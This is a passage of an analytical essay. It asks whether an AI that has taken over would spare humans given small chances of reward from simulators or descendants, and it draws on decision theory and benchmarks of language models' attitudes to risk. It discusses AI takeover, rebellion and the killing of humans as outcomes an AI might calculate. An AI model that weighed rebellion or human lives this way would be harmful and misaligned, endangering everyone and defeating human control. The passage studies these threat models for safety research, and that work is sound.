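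The rule looks much worse in a case from Chappell and Kosonen. An asteroid will destroy the Earth unless one of a billion missiles hits it, and each missile has a known one in a billion chance of doing so. If everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires a missile and everyone dies. Clatterbuck admits that rounding down also seems reckless if the chance is uncertain, anywhere from zero to 1 in 900 million. Her best answer is that people may then act on one of the higher figures, because wasting a missile is much less bad than failing to stop the asteroid. She finds rounding down more acceptable when there are small risks on both sides, such as a terrorist stealing the missile to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

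### Whether this applies especially to simulators

Guesses about simulators seem to be what Clatterbuck has in mind. The AI can't count the simulators, and its experience would be the same with or without them. Its estimate has to combine guesses about how many civilisations survive, whether they keep their promises, and what they want. Another simulator could also play the part of the second mugger. If one possible simulator wants humans alive and another wants them dead, the AI's decision may depend on a difference between two tiny chances that no evidence can settle.

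But poor evidence about a chance doesn't make the chance small. An AI that can't tell whether the chance of repayment is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion has no more reason to round it down to zero than to round it up to 1 in 10. Clatterbuck's argument covers only chances that the evidence can't distinguish from zero.

The AI may also not need a precise estimate of the chance of repayment. In the worked example, sparing humans is worthwhile if that chance is above 1 in 10 million, so estimates ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 all favour sparing them. The threshold is this low because the AI would give up very little by sparing humans.

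If the range goes down to zero, an AI that wrongly spares humans loses a billionth of its resources, while one that wrongly refuses misses out on a hundredth, which is ten million times as much. This resembles the missile case, where Clatterbuck favours acting on a higher figure.

So the lack of evidence is a special reason to round down the chance of a reward from simulators only if simulators who want humans dead seem about as likely as those who want them alive, and seem to offer similar rewards. An AI that accepted Matolcsi's argument about our own descendants would have some evidence about which outcome simulators are more likely to reward, even if it couldn't put a number on the chances.

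### Limits of computation and training

Thornley and MacAskill point out in *Risk-Averse AIs* that maximising expected utility is computationally intractable in general, so a real AI can only approximate it. Any AI has to leave most possibilities out of its calculations, and dropping the least likely ones is an obvious shortcut. Monton similarly argues that people have reason to ignore remote possibilities because there are too many to consider.

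Saving computation is a weak reason to ignore repayment in particular. A good shortcut would depend on the stakes as well as the probability. The AI also wouldn't have to search for the possibility, because people have already described it in detail online. An AI planning to rebuild the Solar System would have enough computing power to consider it.

An AI might behave as though it had a threshold even if nobody designed one. In 10,000 rounds of training, a reward with a 1 in 100,000 chance per round has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all. A system that ignored such rewards would do almost as well in training as one that didn't.

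Training doesn't force an AI to satisfy the axioms either. Thornley and MacAskill expect that a misaligned AI's preferences could be messy, depend on context and fit no simple utility function. They think an AI with their exponential utility function would have little reason to change it, because the function satisfies all four axioms and protects the AI from the usual money pumps. They accept that an AI that could only approximate the function might still be exploited, but it couldn't fix that by changing its preferences. An AI that ignores chances below some threshold could fix its problem by dropping the threshold, so it has more reason to change. But it would judge the change by its current preferences, and might decide that the chance of ever meeting a trader who would exploit it was too small to count.

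### How current models respond to risk

Clatterbuck also co-wrote a recent study of real systems, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked language models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15, repeated each choice 50 times, and estimated the sure amount at which each model switched away from the gamble. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, so it would accept much less than the gamble's average of 10 to avoid the risk. GPT-5.1 switched at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which is effectively risk-neutral because the sure amounts rose in steps of one token.

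The researchers suspect that newer models are more consistent because they calculate the expected value. A model that did this after a takeover would weigh a 1 in 100,000 chance of repayment the same way as any other chance.

Claude Opus 5 was less predictable. It switched at 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.98 when choosing for a human. Its switching point also moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time.

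Even the models that seemed risk-neutral with tokens weren't always risk-neutral when offered dollars. The table shows the share of the gamble's average value that each model would give up to avoid the risk.

| Model | Average prize of $10 | Average prize of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
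| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Within 4% of neutral | Within 4% of neutral |

If this caution kept growing with the stakes, it could matter a great deal to an AI deciding what to do with a universe. But all these gambles had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues say researchers still need to study very small chances of extreme payoffs.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models on gambles with low, medium and high probabilities. Models built for reasoning tended to choose rationally, and their choices depended little on the order or wording of the options. Conversational models chose less rationally and slightly more like humans. Comparisons between open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key reason for the difference.

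Other studies have found more human-like behaviour. Prospect theory is the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people depart from expected utility. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, reports that it often predicts what models choose. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports that the theory fits larger models better than smaller ones but doesn't fit every model.

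An AI that copied humans wouldn't necessarily ignore chances below some threshold. Kahneman and Tversky found that people often give small chances too much weight, though they sometimes ignore very unlikely events. An AI that gave too much weight to a 1 in 100,000 chance of repayment would be easier to persuade than a maximiser would be.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) includes the closest test to the choice about humanity, using older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. One question offers a choice between a sure $5 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of $5,000, and another offers the same amounts as losses. Over six questions about preferences, the larger and more advanced models tended to answer more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, and Claude 2 to one. But a 1 in 1,000 chance is ten times Buffon's threshold, so a model with that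 threshold would treat the two $5,000 questions exactly as a maximiser does.

The St Petersburg game could reveal a lower threshold. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment that asks models how much they would pay to play, then changes the game in several ways, including capping the prize. In the simple version of the game, an AI with Buffon's threshold would place no value on raising the cap beyond about 8,000 coins, whereas a maximiser would value every increase. A low bid alone wouldn't identify a threshold, because a model might be imitating people or have little use for more coins.

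No published experiment appears to test whether a model would accept a tiny certain loss for a very small chance of a much larger reward. Such a test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could keep the expected reward at a hundred times the loss while lowering the chance of receiving it from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion. A model that maximised expected value would accept every time. A model that ignored chances below a fixed threshold would start refusing at the same chance however small the loss was, while one with bounded utility would accept lower chances as the loss shrank. The answers might not predict what an AI would do with real power, a warning Mikaelson and colleagues also give about their own gambles.

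### Training an AI's attitude to risk

Developers already change how models respond to risk, perhaps without intending to. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk appetite by 2% to 8%.

Thornley and MacAskill want developers to make models more risk-averse deliberately. They recommend measuring how risk-averse current models are and testing several ways to increase it. A developer could describe the desired attitude in the documents used for training, or train a model on hypothetical gambles. More ambitiously, it could offer the model gambles for real money and let the model spend its winnings, subject to safety checks. They suggest training only on prizes below $1,000 and then testing with prizes of up to $100,000,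 to see whether the model stays cautious at higher stakes.

Early results are mixed. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and then tested it on astronomically large ones. The model chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training and between 39% and 70% afterwards, depending on the method. The researchers conclude that this isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard.

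Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described a risk-averse character and trained four Qwen and Gemma models to behave like it. When they changed the format of the questions, their best Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on average. Models trained directly on the original format did so between 46% and 57% of the time. On Gemma, the direct methods did as well or better. The largest Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down favourable gambles whenever the choice was close. All four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which could make an AI less willing to delay its expansion for the sake of humans.

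Risk aversion might not help humans after a takeover. Thornley and MacAskill think an AI's general tendency to prefer likely, modest payments to unlikely, enormous ones would give some protection against rebellion. But once an AI has taken over, killing humans brings a modest and nearly certain gain, while sparing them offers only an unlikely reward. An AI that had learned only this general tendency would probably not spare them.

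Learning the exact utility function wouldn't always help either. In Thornley and MacAskill's main example, the AI would pay at most a tenth of a cent for a 1 in 100,000 chance of any reward, if its other wealth would be the same whether or not the reward came. An offer from a distant trading partner could be like this, because the AI would already own galaxies when the payment came. The function helps humans only if the AI would otherwise be poor in the world where it was paid, as with Matolcsi's simulators.

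An AI that has taken over may also be one on which this training failed, since a properly risk-averse AI would often have accepted payment instead of rebelling. It is therefore more likely than other AIs to be close to risk-neutral at ordinary odds. It could still have a threshold below which it ignores small probabilities. For example, it could attempt a takeover with a 50% chance of success but ignore a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rewarded for sparing humanity.
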